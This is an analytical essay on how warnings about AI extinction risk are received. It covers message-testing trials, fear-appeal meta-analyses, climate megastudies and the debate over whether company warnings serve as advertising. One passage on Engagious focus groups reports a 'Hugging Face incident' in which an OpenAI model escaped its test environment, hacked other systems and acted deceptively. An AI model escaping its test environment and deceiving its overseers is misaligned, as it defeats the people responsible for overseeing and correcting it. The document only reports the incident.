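Only three messages represented each theme. A single message, about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real, greatly lowered the mental health score. Without it, the theme would have scored about average. The existential risk score may also partly reflect the particular sentences used. Weapons of mass destruction scored better than existential risk, although both themes involve death on a huge scale, which again suggests that people don't simply refuse to think about it.

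The second study, Social Change Lab's British trial from March 2026, tested eleven arguments. On its index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14, the lowest of all. The group adds in ZNetwork's *The data center fight is going global* that anger, rather than fear or anxiety, was the emotion most strongly associated with action.

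So the two studies agree about the bottom of the list but not about the top. Jobs did best in the American test but only moderately well in the British one, where the environment did best. The American test didn't include the environment as a theme. The ranking also depends on whether people are asked what concerns them or what they would act on. According to The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026), Social Change Lab's research found that AI-enabled warfare caused the most concern. The network concluded that warfare was therefore the most likely cause of protest, but it ranked behind the environment when people were asked about their willingness to act.

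The environmental message may have scored best mainly because readers could see how to act on it, rather than because the harm was larger or nearer. As ZNetwork points out, a data centre needs a planning application, a water permit and local officials willing to approve it. Readers can imagine going to a meeting and stopping one, but they may care at least as much about extinction and have no idea what to do. An extinction message that ended with a concrete request might have scored higher.

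### Why a ranking doesn't measure persuasion

People can rank a message last even though it changes more minds than the others. Suppose that 20 per cent of people would sign a petition for AI regulation without reading anything. Among people who read about jobs, 22 per cent sign it, and among people who read about extinction, 25 per cent do. The extinction message has won over more than twice as many people. Yet most people who saw both messages might find the one about jobs more compelling, because they already agreed with it.

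These numbers are invented, and the real ones might favour jobs by a wide margin. We can't work out the real ones from the ranking, because everyone in it saw a mixture of messages and there was no control group. Its scores also only compare the six themes with each other, so a theme's rank doesn't show whether it persuades people.

People are also unreliable judges of what would move them. In *Tell don't ask*, Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters (2026) worked with the British branch of the climate group Extinction Rebellion on a randomised trial with over 350,000 Facebook users in three cities. People had asked for gentle, polite messages, according to Shreedhar, who is quoted in LSE's *How climate movements can use social media*. But adverts that told people what to do, with pictures of floods, drew more clicks than adverts that asked politely. Clicking on an advert is a small act, but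 it is still evidence of how people actually behave.

A second difficulty is that an average hides small groups of enthusiasts, and a campaign may need only a small group. If nine people in ten ranked extinction last and the tenth ranked it first, its average score would be very low, but a tenth of American adults is over 25 million people. Trippenbach and colleagues note that early warnings of mortal danger moved people already in the AI safety community to act. They treat these people as unusual, which is probably right. A campaign can still look for such people if it wants a few thousand committed volunteers, but not if it wants to swing an election.

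Social Change Lab's trial avoids some of these problems because it assigned readers at random and offered a real petition. Over a quarter of readers signed, but that figure covers the whole trial, and the case against naming extinction depends on how signing rates differed between texts. An index score of 14 against 100 shows the order of the texts, but not whether their signing rates differed by two percentage points or twenty.

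The ranking of the middle texts is probably less certain than that of the top and bottom ones. If each of the 3,467 participants read only one of the eleven texts, each text had about 315 readers, and the margin of error for comparing two texts would be about ±0.16 SD. The group acknowledged in its funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk experimental message testing*, that messages that work in an experiment might not work outside one.

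Still, extinction ranked last in two studies that used different methods in different countries. People who think extinction is the best opening for a mass campaign need evidence of their own, and so far they have mostly offered experience with politicians and with people who chose to listen.

### What makes a catastrophe believable

A low ranking also doesn't show what put people off. For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Rethink Priorities showed a new sample the one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), asked whether they agreed, and sorted the reasons given by those who didn't. The most common objection, from roughly a third of them, was that other problems mattered more. About a quarter rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction.

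These objections call for different responses. The statement ranks AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, so someone who thinks nuclear war is more pressing may disagree with it even if they are worried about AI. A speaker can avoid that problem by leaving out the comparison, but if people don't believe AI could kill everyone, the speaker has to give them a reason to believe it.

A real incident may be one such reason. In July and August 2026, the American research firm Engagious ran focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who used dials to show their reactions as they listened to a script. The July script said people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, had warned about it. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals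 found this fairly convincing and conservatives didn't.

In August, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment, hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. The firm concluded that participants now thought a catastrophe was possible, though they had dismissed it as speculation in July.

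This fits the idea that unfamiliarity is the main obstacle, but the evidence is weak. Focus groups are small, and Engagious didn't randomly assign people to hear one script or the other. It also changed other things between the rounds. For example, the August script admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, and participants responded by naming films such as *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. That admission might have helped as much as the incident did, since it shows sceptical listeners that the speaker knows how her warning sounds.

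Hou and colleagues gave one group articles on catastrophic risk, and the result suggests that people's views can shift in one sitting even without such a story. The researchers included this "Doomsday" reading to check that their questions could detect a change. The Bayes factor for a shift to a darker view of AI's effect on society was about 147,000, which means a change was almost certain but doesn't measure its size.

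The fall in readers' faith in safety testing (Bayes factor of about 37) is harder to trust. Readers answered the same question about AI's effect on society before and after the reading, but the questions about testing changed, and everyone got them in the same order. If the testing questions asked after the reading described tasks that testing does less well, readers would have expressed more doubt whatever they had read. The questions about losing control of AI had the same problem, which may be why that result was inconclusive.

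If the fall in faith was real, it matters to campaigners, many of whom want governments to require safety tests before companies release new models. A reader who concludes that tests don't work may want something stricter, such as a ban, or may decide that regulation is pointless.

How a story is told also matters. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* describes an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one story about harm from AI. Concern rose after every story, but it rose more after stories with an identifiable victim than after those that gave statistics. Readers also rated the stories about individuals as more vivid, which statistically accounted for the difference in concern.

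Nearer harms have an advantage here because journalists can interview a bereaved parent or a laid-off translator, while nobody has yet died in an AI takeover. But an extinction message can also be about one person instead of statistics and abstractions, because a writer can invent a character, as novelists do for other disasters. When a story about one teenager is more effective than a sentence about the human race, some of the difference probably comes from the focus on one person rather than from the nearness of the harm.

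### Everyone, or almost everyone

People who warn of extinction usually assume that saying "everyone" could die makes the warning much stronger than saying "billions of people" could. The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. He believed the difference between the two wars was far greater, because only the second would prevent everything humanity might have gone on to do.

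Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested this in studies published in 2019, with 2,507 participants from Britain and the United States. They asked about a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people and one that kills everyone. Participants thought humanity should prevent extinction, but in the American sample only about 23 per cent thought the difference between the two catastrophes was greater than the difference between no catastrophe and the one that kills 80 per cent.

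Small changes to the question produced very different answers. When the catastrophe killed zebras instead of people, about 44 per cent thought losing the last fifth was a greater loss than losing the first four-fifths. When it made people infertile without killing them, about 47 per cent did. When participants read that survivors would build a future far better than the present, about 77 per cent did. People seem to care about humanity's future when prompted to think about it, but in the basic version they were thinking about the people who would die.

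This suggests that "AI could kill billions of people" would sound nearly as terrible to most readers as "AI could kill everyone". The first warning may also be easier to believe, since a reader who thinks people on a few islands or submarines would survive can still accept it. Some speakers think extinction is much worse because of all the people who would never be born. They would have to explain that, since few listeners will think of it themselves.

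Speakers who think everyone would die, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, needn't describe something milder because of this finding. But people who expect a very large disaster short of extinction, and sign statements about "extinction" because it sounds strongest, probably gain little and lose some credibility.

### Would worry about jobs lead to rules on superintelligence?

Messages about jobs and children may mobilise more people, but they help prevent extinction only if those people end up supporting policies that also reduce that risk. Trippenbach and colleagues think this can happen. A public angry about chatbots and suicide might press for safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and whistleblower protection, all of which would also help against larger dangers. They compare this to how separate campaigns on air quality, wildlife and energy grew into a single environmental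 movement.

Britain offers a partial precedent for a law growing beyond the harm that prompted it. In 2022 a coroner found that harmful online content had contributed to the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old. Her father's campaign helped bring about the Online Safety Act of 2023, which covers far more than the kind of material she saw. The Contentious Politics of AI Network reports that in early 2026, after a scandal over sexual images made by the chatbot Grok, the government announced it would tighten the act to include AI chatbots. The act is still about what people encounter online.

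Trippenbach and colleagues admit that their plan could stall. Politicians might respond with parental controls or age limits, which would calm the public without making a dangerous model any safer. Opposition to data centres has a similar weakness. In 2021 Meta proposed a large one outside Zeewolde, a Dutch town of just over 22,000 people. Residents, farmers and climate activists fought the plan, and ZNetwork reports that Meta gave up in July 2022. The Netherlands now allows the largest centres at only two sites. The town won, but Meta could build elsewhere. Local refusals would slow AI only if enough places refused that companies ran short of computing power.

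In Engagious's July groups, people supported all six policies described to them, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included government tests for dangerous capabilities, compulsory reporting of incidents and a "kill switch" for emergencies. Conservatives disliked "more regulation" in general but were more open to particular measures. This evidence favours starting with nearer harms, because a campaigner who wants any of the six policies may not need to persuade people that AI could kill them.

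That is much less likely to work for a worldwide ban on building superintelligence, which would be expensive, hard to enforce, and give up benefits that many people want. Someone who has heard only about jobs may reasonably prefer retraining or a tax on AI companies. Soares has the stronger case here, because the main reason for a ban is the danger of extinction, which a milder message leaves out. A speaker who wants a ban but talks only about jobs also risks looking dishonest when listeners discover that she is really worried about extinction.

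A speaker can combine the two approaches. Engagious recommends a script that starts with present problems, moves on to the Hugging Face incident, then describes possible catastrophes and ends with policies. That order lets a speaker be open about extinction without expecting people to accept it immediately. Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that describing catastrophes wouldn't reduce people's concern about present problems, though they didn't test both kinds of message together.

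### Separating the harm from the wording

An experiment could test how much of the weaker response to extinction warnings comes from the harm itself. Researchers would write texts that independently vary the harm (extinction or mass unemployment), the date (within five years or within forty) and the presentation (one named person's story or statistics). The eight combinations would include a distant, statistical text about unemployment and a near, personal one about extinction. A control group would read something unrelated. Every text would end with the same request, so that neither harm had the advantage of an obvious remedy.

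With 800 people per combination, researchers could compare 3,200 readers of extinction texts with 3,200 readers of job texts and have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.07 SD. They could use the same 6,400 people to compare the dates and the styles of telling. Testing whether a named person helps extinction texts more than job texts would divide the sample into four, so the effect would have to be about 0.14 SD for them to detect it with the same probability. Each combination should also have several versions, so that one clumsy sentence can't ruin the results for a whole theme, as it nearly did for mental health.

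If warnings about extinction did as well as warnings about unemployment when both used the same dates and style of description, campaigners could keep warning about extinction and change how they describe it. If extinction warnings still came last, campaigners would have a much better reason to lead with another harm.

A second experiment could test whether the order of the warnings matters. One group would read about present harms and then extinction, another would read the same paragraphs in the opposite order, and two more would read about only present harms or only extinction. All four groups would then say whether they supported safety tests, job retraining and a ban on superintelligence, and could sign a real petition for each. The petitions need to be separate because a text about jobs could easily produce the most signatures overall but none for the ban.

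## Fear, remedies and the step from concern to action

Someone who comes to believe that AI could kill everyone might sign a petition or change the subject. Psychologists have studied such reactions since the 1950s, mostly with warnings about smoking, disease and dangerous driving. They define a fear appeal as a message that tries to frighten people into following a recommendation. Hubinger's "more than 10 per cent" meets only half of that definition, because he didn't recommend anything.

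### Judging the threat, then the remedy

Worthington, in *Fear Appeals*, describes the extended parallel process model as the theory that researchers now use most often. The communication researcher Kim Witte published it in 1992. In her account, people respond to a frightening message in stages:

1. They judge the threat, meaning how bad the harm would be and how likely it is to happen to them. If it seems trivial or remote, they lose interest.
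2. If the threat seems serious, they become afraid and judge the remedy. They consider whether it works (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy).
3. If they think they could do something that works, they try to control the danger by following the advice. If they don't, they try to control their fear instead, for example by avoiding the subject, denying the danger or deciding that the speaker is manipulating them.

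Witte (1992), in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals*, argued that fear alone leads people to reject a message, while their judgements about the threat and the remedy can lead them to accept it. A smoker who reads about lung cancer may book an appointment with her doctor if she thinks she could quit, but she may stop reading if she has already failed five times. A more frightening message should therefore help when people believe in the remedy and do harm when they don't.

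The theory is harder to apply to AI because people can't protect themselves from a superintelligence on their own, the way a smoker can by quitting. Someone worried about AI has to believe that people like her can get a policy adopted, a belief psychologists call collective efficacy, and also that the policy would work. If she gives a campaign a 20 per cent chance of winning a treaty, and the treaty a 50 per cent chance of preventing disaster, she sees only a 10 per cent chance that the campaign will prevent disaster. She may also doubt that her own signature makes any difference.

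### What hundreds of experiments found

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. Each experiment compared people who saw a fear appeal with people who saw a milder message or none. On average, the fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour 0.29 standard deviations towards the recommendation.

| Kind of fear appeal | Average effect |
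|---|---|
| Included a statement about efficacy | 0.43 SD |
| Included no such statement | 0.21 SD |
| Recommended doing something once | 0.43 SD |
| Recommended doing something repeatedly | 0.21 SD |
| Stressed both the severity of the harm and the reader's own risk | 0.39 SD |
| Stressed neither | 0.12 SD (not significant) |

Fear appeals that included a statement about efficacy had about twice the effect of those that didn't. But those without one still worked on average, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no kind of message, audience or recommendation for which fear appeals reliably backfired. These findings support a weak version of the theory, that a remedy makes fear more useful, and count against a strong version, that fear without a remedy is worse than saying nothing. Very frightening messages did no better or worse than moderately frightening ones, though only 21 samples allowed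 that comparison.

Some experiments fit the theory much better than the average result does. In a 2009 study of smokers by Norman Wong and Joseph Cappella, a more threatening message had a large effect on intentions to quit (0.81 SD) when it included a lot of information about efficacy, but no effect (−0.01 SD) when it included little.

Tannenbaum and colleagues also tested three predictions from terror management theory about messages that contained the word "death", and none of them held. On average, these messages had a positive effect, both on the same day and more than two weeks later. These results bear on the suggestion by Trippenbach and colleagues that reminders of death make people dismiss a warning.

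These results may not fully apply to AI warnings. Readers of a leaflet about smoking know they could stop, even if the leaflet doesn't say so. Few people who read that AI might kill everyone know of anything they could do, so leaving the remedy out of an AI warning may do more harm than leaving it out of the leaflet.

Researchers also measured the outcome on the same day in about four fifths of the samples, and often measured only attitudes or intentions. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found only one study that had checked whether people got vaccinated. In that study, adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference.

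A newer analysis, *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022), covered intentions and behaviour but not attitudes. It combined 158 comparisons and found an average effect of 0.31 SD. The effect was 0.35 SD when the message said that the remedy worked and 0.18 SD when it did not. Telling people that they were able to carry out the remedy made no clear difference (0.29 SD with such a statement and 0.31 SD without). However, only one study in the analysis varied the two kinds of statement independently, so it is too early to conclude that reassuring people about their own abilities is useless.

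Across 11 comparisons on environmental and social topics, the effect was only 0.06 SD. These topics are probably the closest to AI, because one person can't solve an environmental problem or reduce AI risk alone. Tannenbaum and colleagues had found 0.24 SD for a similar category, but their data were compatible with anything from 0.02 to 0.45. So a frightening message about AI may well have a smaller effect, perhaps a much smaller one, than a message about smoking.

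### Bleak messages and disbelief

The best-known evidence that bleak messages backfire comes from *Apocalypse Soon?*, a 2011 paper by Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer. They argued that many people need to believe the world is fair, and that warnings about innocent children suffering from climate change threaten this belief. Some people protect that belief by deciding the warnings are false.

*Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a first experiment in which 97 Berkeley students read an article about the dire effects of climate change. Some read a version that ended with possible solutions, and others read one that ended by suggesting there might be none. Among students who strongly believed in a just world, the hopeful ending reduced scepticism about climate change and the bleak one increased it. Other students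 didn't show this pattern.

Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* describes the second experiment, in which 45 people unscrambled sentences before seeing a frightening message. The half whose sentences suggested that the world is just became more sceptical than the others. With 22 or 23 people per group, a difference had to exceed about 0.6 SD to be significant. This is twice the average effect of a fear appeal, so a study this small can detect an effect only if it is unusually large or exaggerated by chance.

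The original researchers shared this concern. In *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change*, Willer, Abeles and colleagues (2021) called the 2011 experiments underpowered, meaning too small to be reliable, and proposed to repeat them with 6,860 people.

Other well-known findings about climate messages have turned out weaker than expected. In *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) repeated tests of three highly cited strategies on 3,216 people and found limited evidence that they were persuasive. They then tested the ten most-cited strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six of these changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, but none increased donations.

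Hopeful messages can have drawbacks too. *Can you picture it* (2025) describes an experiment in which American adults saw positive or negative pictures of the future climate, or both. The positive ones brought risks as well as benefits. Telling people about a bright future with AI could plausibly lead them to assume someone else is taking care of the problem.

### Sharing a warning and planting a tree

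The 63-country climate trial gives much better evidence about bleak messages because it was far larger and measured several outcomes. One group read what the researchers called a "doom and gloom" passage. The passage, as quoted in Resilience, said that readers who worried about polar bears and rising seas were "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible".

In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) report that this passage made people 12.1 percentage points more willing to share information about climate change on social media, a larger increase than any of the other ten interventions produced. People agreed to share a tip about how far eating less meat and dairy reduces emissions, not the passage itself. They had just read something frightening when the researchers gave them this helpful task, which took a few seconds.

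Participants could also help to plant real trees by doing a dull task. They searched pages of numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit, and the researchers paid for one tree for each page completed, up to eight. People completed 5.2 pages on average, and those who had read the gloomy passage completed fewer than the control group.

The gloomy passage may have reduced tree planting by making it seem pointless. But people also planted fewer trees after writing a letter to a future generation or reading about working together, neither of which is gloomy. The interventions that reduced tree planting were the ones that took longest, so participants may have run out of time or patience. When Vlasceanu and colleagues allowed for the time each intervention took, some of the reductions remained.

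The passage also lowered support for climate policy among people whose initial belief in climate change was low or moderate. The trial included few such people, and average belief was about 86 on a scale of 0 to 100. Far more people doubt that AI could cause extinction. If they react to gloomy warnings about AI in the same way, the loss of support could matter more than it did for climate change.

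Campaigners probably can't rely on intuition to tell which messages will make people act. In a related study, academics and members of the public tried to predict the American results. The academics were better at predicting how the interventions would affect beliefs and policy support, but neither group could predict their effect on tree planting.

### Promises, letters and donations

A larger American trial, *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026), tested how 17 interventions affected political action on climate change among 31,324 people. Participants said what they would do, and they could also donate real money and write a letter to their representative, which the researchers delivered. The control group's answers show how much the choice of measure matters.

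| Action | Share of control group | How researchers measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting climate-friendly politicians | 68% | Promise |
| Attending a climate march | 65% | Promise |
| Donating to an environmental organisation | 49% | Real donation |
| Writing to a representative | 41% | Real letter |
| Subscribing to a climate group's newsletter | 22% | Participant's own report |
| Signing a petition | 19% | Participant's own report |

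Sixty-five per cent of Americans is well over 150 million people, far more than go to climate marches. Even the figures for letters and donations are probably much higher than they would be outside a survey, where nobody puts the letter in front of people.

The most consistently effective intervention focused on collective efficacy. Participants read that campaigners such as the Sunrise Movement had helped bring about the Inflation Reduction Act, an American climate law, and that taking part makes people happier. They then wrote about their own experiences. The exercise raised a combined measure of public advocacy, such as joining groups and starting conversations, by 10 percentage points, and a measure of political advocacy by 6. Further analysis suggested it worked mainly by strengthening people's belief that they could succeed together.

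A different message, that protecting the environment is patriotic, worked best for the letters alone. People who had read it had 27 per cent higher odds of writing to their representative, which would raise the share who wrote from 41 to about 47 per cent. A message about keeping America's natural world pure worked best for donations. It also increased financial advocacy among Republicans the most, while most other messages had little effect on them.

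Voelkel and colleagues found that no message increased donations, but they tested short texts. Many of Goldwert's participants also had to write something, which takes more effort and may have made them more committed. Goldwert and colleagues couldn't tell whether the effects lasted, because only a quarter of participants answered again two weeks later.

AI campaigners could copy the efficacy message, but they would need a similar success story. One is California's law on catastrophic risks from advanced models, though it does much less than a worldwide agreement on superintelligence would. Campaigners could also cite the treaty that phased out ozone-destroying chemicals. Sceptical readers may answer that those chemicals had substitutes and that fewer companies were trying to profit from them.

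### "Doomed by 2030" and "doomed unless we do X"

Both warnings describe the same outcome, but only the one with "unless we do X" includes a remedy. The AI-message experiments described so far did not compare the two, so any conclusion about which works better is an inference from research on health and climate.

Witte's theory predicts that people frightened by "we are doomed by 2030" will mostly try to control their fear. They may stop reading, make a joke or decide that the speaker is a crank. Even without fear, a listener who takes the sentence literally would be right to do nothing, because signing a petition is a waste of time if we really are doomed. A speaker who thinks the disaster is preventable should avoid "doomed", because it misstates her view and discourages people from acting.

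Warnings that name a remedy ("unless we do X") should work better than those that don't, but perhaps not by much. In Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis, fear appeals had an effect 0.17 SD larger when they included a statement that the remedy works. The gain could be smaller for a problem that no individual can solve. If it were 0.06 SD, an experiment would need about 4,400 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it.

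Which remedy a warning proposes probably matters more than the word "unless". A worldwide ban on superintelligence is in proportion to the danger, but many people will think it can't be done, while signing a petition is easy but seems too small to prevent human extinction. A speaker can deal with both problems by asking for something small and explaining how it could lead to something large. For example, she might ask listeners to write to a particular senator about a particular bill, then explain why other countries might follow if it passed. Since fear appeals work better for things people do once, asking for a letter may also work better than asking people to join a group.

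If the speaker also gives a near date, the proposed remedy has to be one that can work in time. Someone who says "by 2030" and proposes a treaty needs to explain why governments could agree on it by then.

Speakers who don't know of a remedy they expect to work can still ask for more research, or for more time to do it, without pretending that either would make people safe.

### What people heard in September 2026

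In September 2026, prominent people gave the public several versions of such warnings within a few weeks. Coxon's resignation post, quoted in Serazio's *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), warned that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". In terms of Witte's theory, the post and Hubinger's reply both described an extremely severe and near threat, with very little about what anyone could do.

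The heads of the leading companies backed a remedy: Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported him. On 29 September, President Trump met AI executives at the White House, and companies signed voluntary commitments.

For an ordinary listener, this was a mixed message about efficacy. It showed that powerful people took the danger seriously and that something could be done. But the people who could slow AI down were company heads and politicians, and a worried voter still had to work out for herself what to do. She might even have concluded that the danger was already being dealt with.

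Naming a remedy was also not enough in the past. Serazio points out that the open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments", which Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed in March 2023, asked companies to immediately stop developing more powerful systems. The companies carried on, and investors then spent hundreds of billions of dollars on AI.

The huge audience for Coxon's post and the concern in that month's polls are not evidence that people acted. A view of the post may last only a second, and one person can account for several views. To find out whether the warnings led people to act, researchers would need daily counts of petition signatures, calls to legislators' offices and protest attendance, starting well before the post.

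Votes are even harder to interpret. The American midterm elections took place weeks later, in November, but voters chose between candidates who also disagreed about prices, immigration and much else. Few voters considered AI a top issue in the June poll that Jain describes. A candidate who wanted to regulate AI could have won or lost for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Separating the wording from the news

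Even perfect records of what people did wouldn't show which wording worked. Suppose a petition for AI regulation got 1,000 signatures in the week before Coxon's post and 6,000 in the week after. The extra 5,000 people might have responded to the phrase "by the end of the decade", but they might equally have signed because an insider gave up a job at a leading company, because they had heard Amodei, or only because news stories linked to the petition. If Coxon had written "AI could kill us all" without giving a date, perhaps just as many would have signed.

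Comparing different warnings from the same month doesn't isolate the effect of wording. Christiano and Hubinger worded theirs very differently, but they also had different jobs and reached different audiences. Anyone who heard Christiano had probably heard about Coxon as well.

A campaign group could isolate the effect of the wording by sending two versions of the same email. Half of its mailing list, chosen at random, would read that AI could kill everyone by 2030, and the other half would read the same warning with "unless governments agree to limit it" added. Both emails would come from the same person on the same day and link to the same petition. If about 2 per cent of people normally signed, the group would need roughly 21,000 people in each half to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 2.4 per cent.

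People on such a list already care about AI, so they might respond differently from the general public. The group could run the same comparison with advertisements on social media, as Extinction Rebellion's British branch did for climate change. Either test would measure what people did, which few of the experiments on AI messages have done.

### Are the warnings advertising?

Many people suspect that AI companies talk about extinction because it makes their products sound powerful. In a careful version of this argument, Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, says that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology, and that nothing sounds more powerful than something that could end civilisation. A technology that could do that also seems certain to manage everyday tasks such as answering email. He notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are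 both considering selling shares to the public at valuations of around a trillion dollars.

Coxon had tried to head off this suspicion, writing, "This is not a marketing stunt." Serazio replies that a warning can be sincere, and even correct, and still help sell the product. He calls the warnings part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not". This makes his claim more plausible than an accusation of lying but also less damaging, because a warning that happens to help a company may still be true.

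Some evidence suggests that the warnings are not good advertising. Serazio has studied more than seventy AI commercials, and the ones he describes show AI organising book clubs and helping to write eulogies. Companies seem to prefer advertising convenience. He also calls AI deeply unpopular, and telling people that it might kill them seems unlikely to change that. But investors may react differently from customers, since they might see a frightening product as a valuable one.

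The suspicion that the warnings are meant to promote the AI business also fits some speakers much better than others. Yudkowsky and Soares want nobody to build superintelligence, an outcome that would ruin that business. Amodei runs a company that would profit if investors believed AI was powerful, though it would also lose revenue if governments made it slow down.

Suspicion that a warning is really advertising can weaken it, whether or not the suspicion is correct. In Witte's theory, people can control their fear by deciding that a speaker is manipulating them, so the suspicion gives frightened listeners a convenient reason to stop worrying. Sceptical listeners may sensibly respond by looking for other evidence. Speakers can't remove the suspicion by denying it, because someone who was advertising would deny it too.

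AI executives who warn of extinction may be more convincing if they also ask for something that would cost them money. An executive who only says "AI could kill everyone" gets free publicity. He is harder to accuse of advertising if he also asks for a law that would delay his own company's next model. Even then, a company that is ahead might welcome a slowdown that also stopped rivals from catching up, so listeners should check who would have to slow down.
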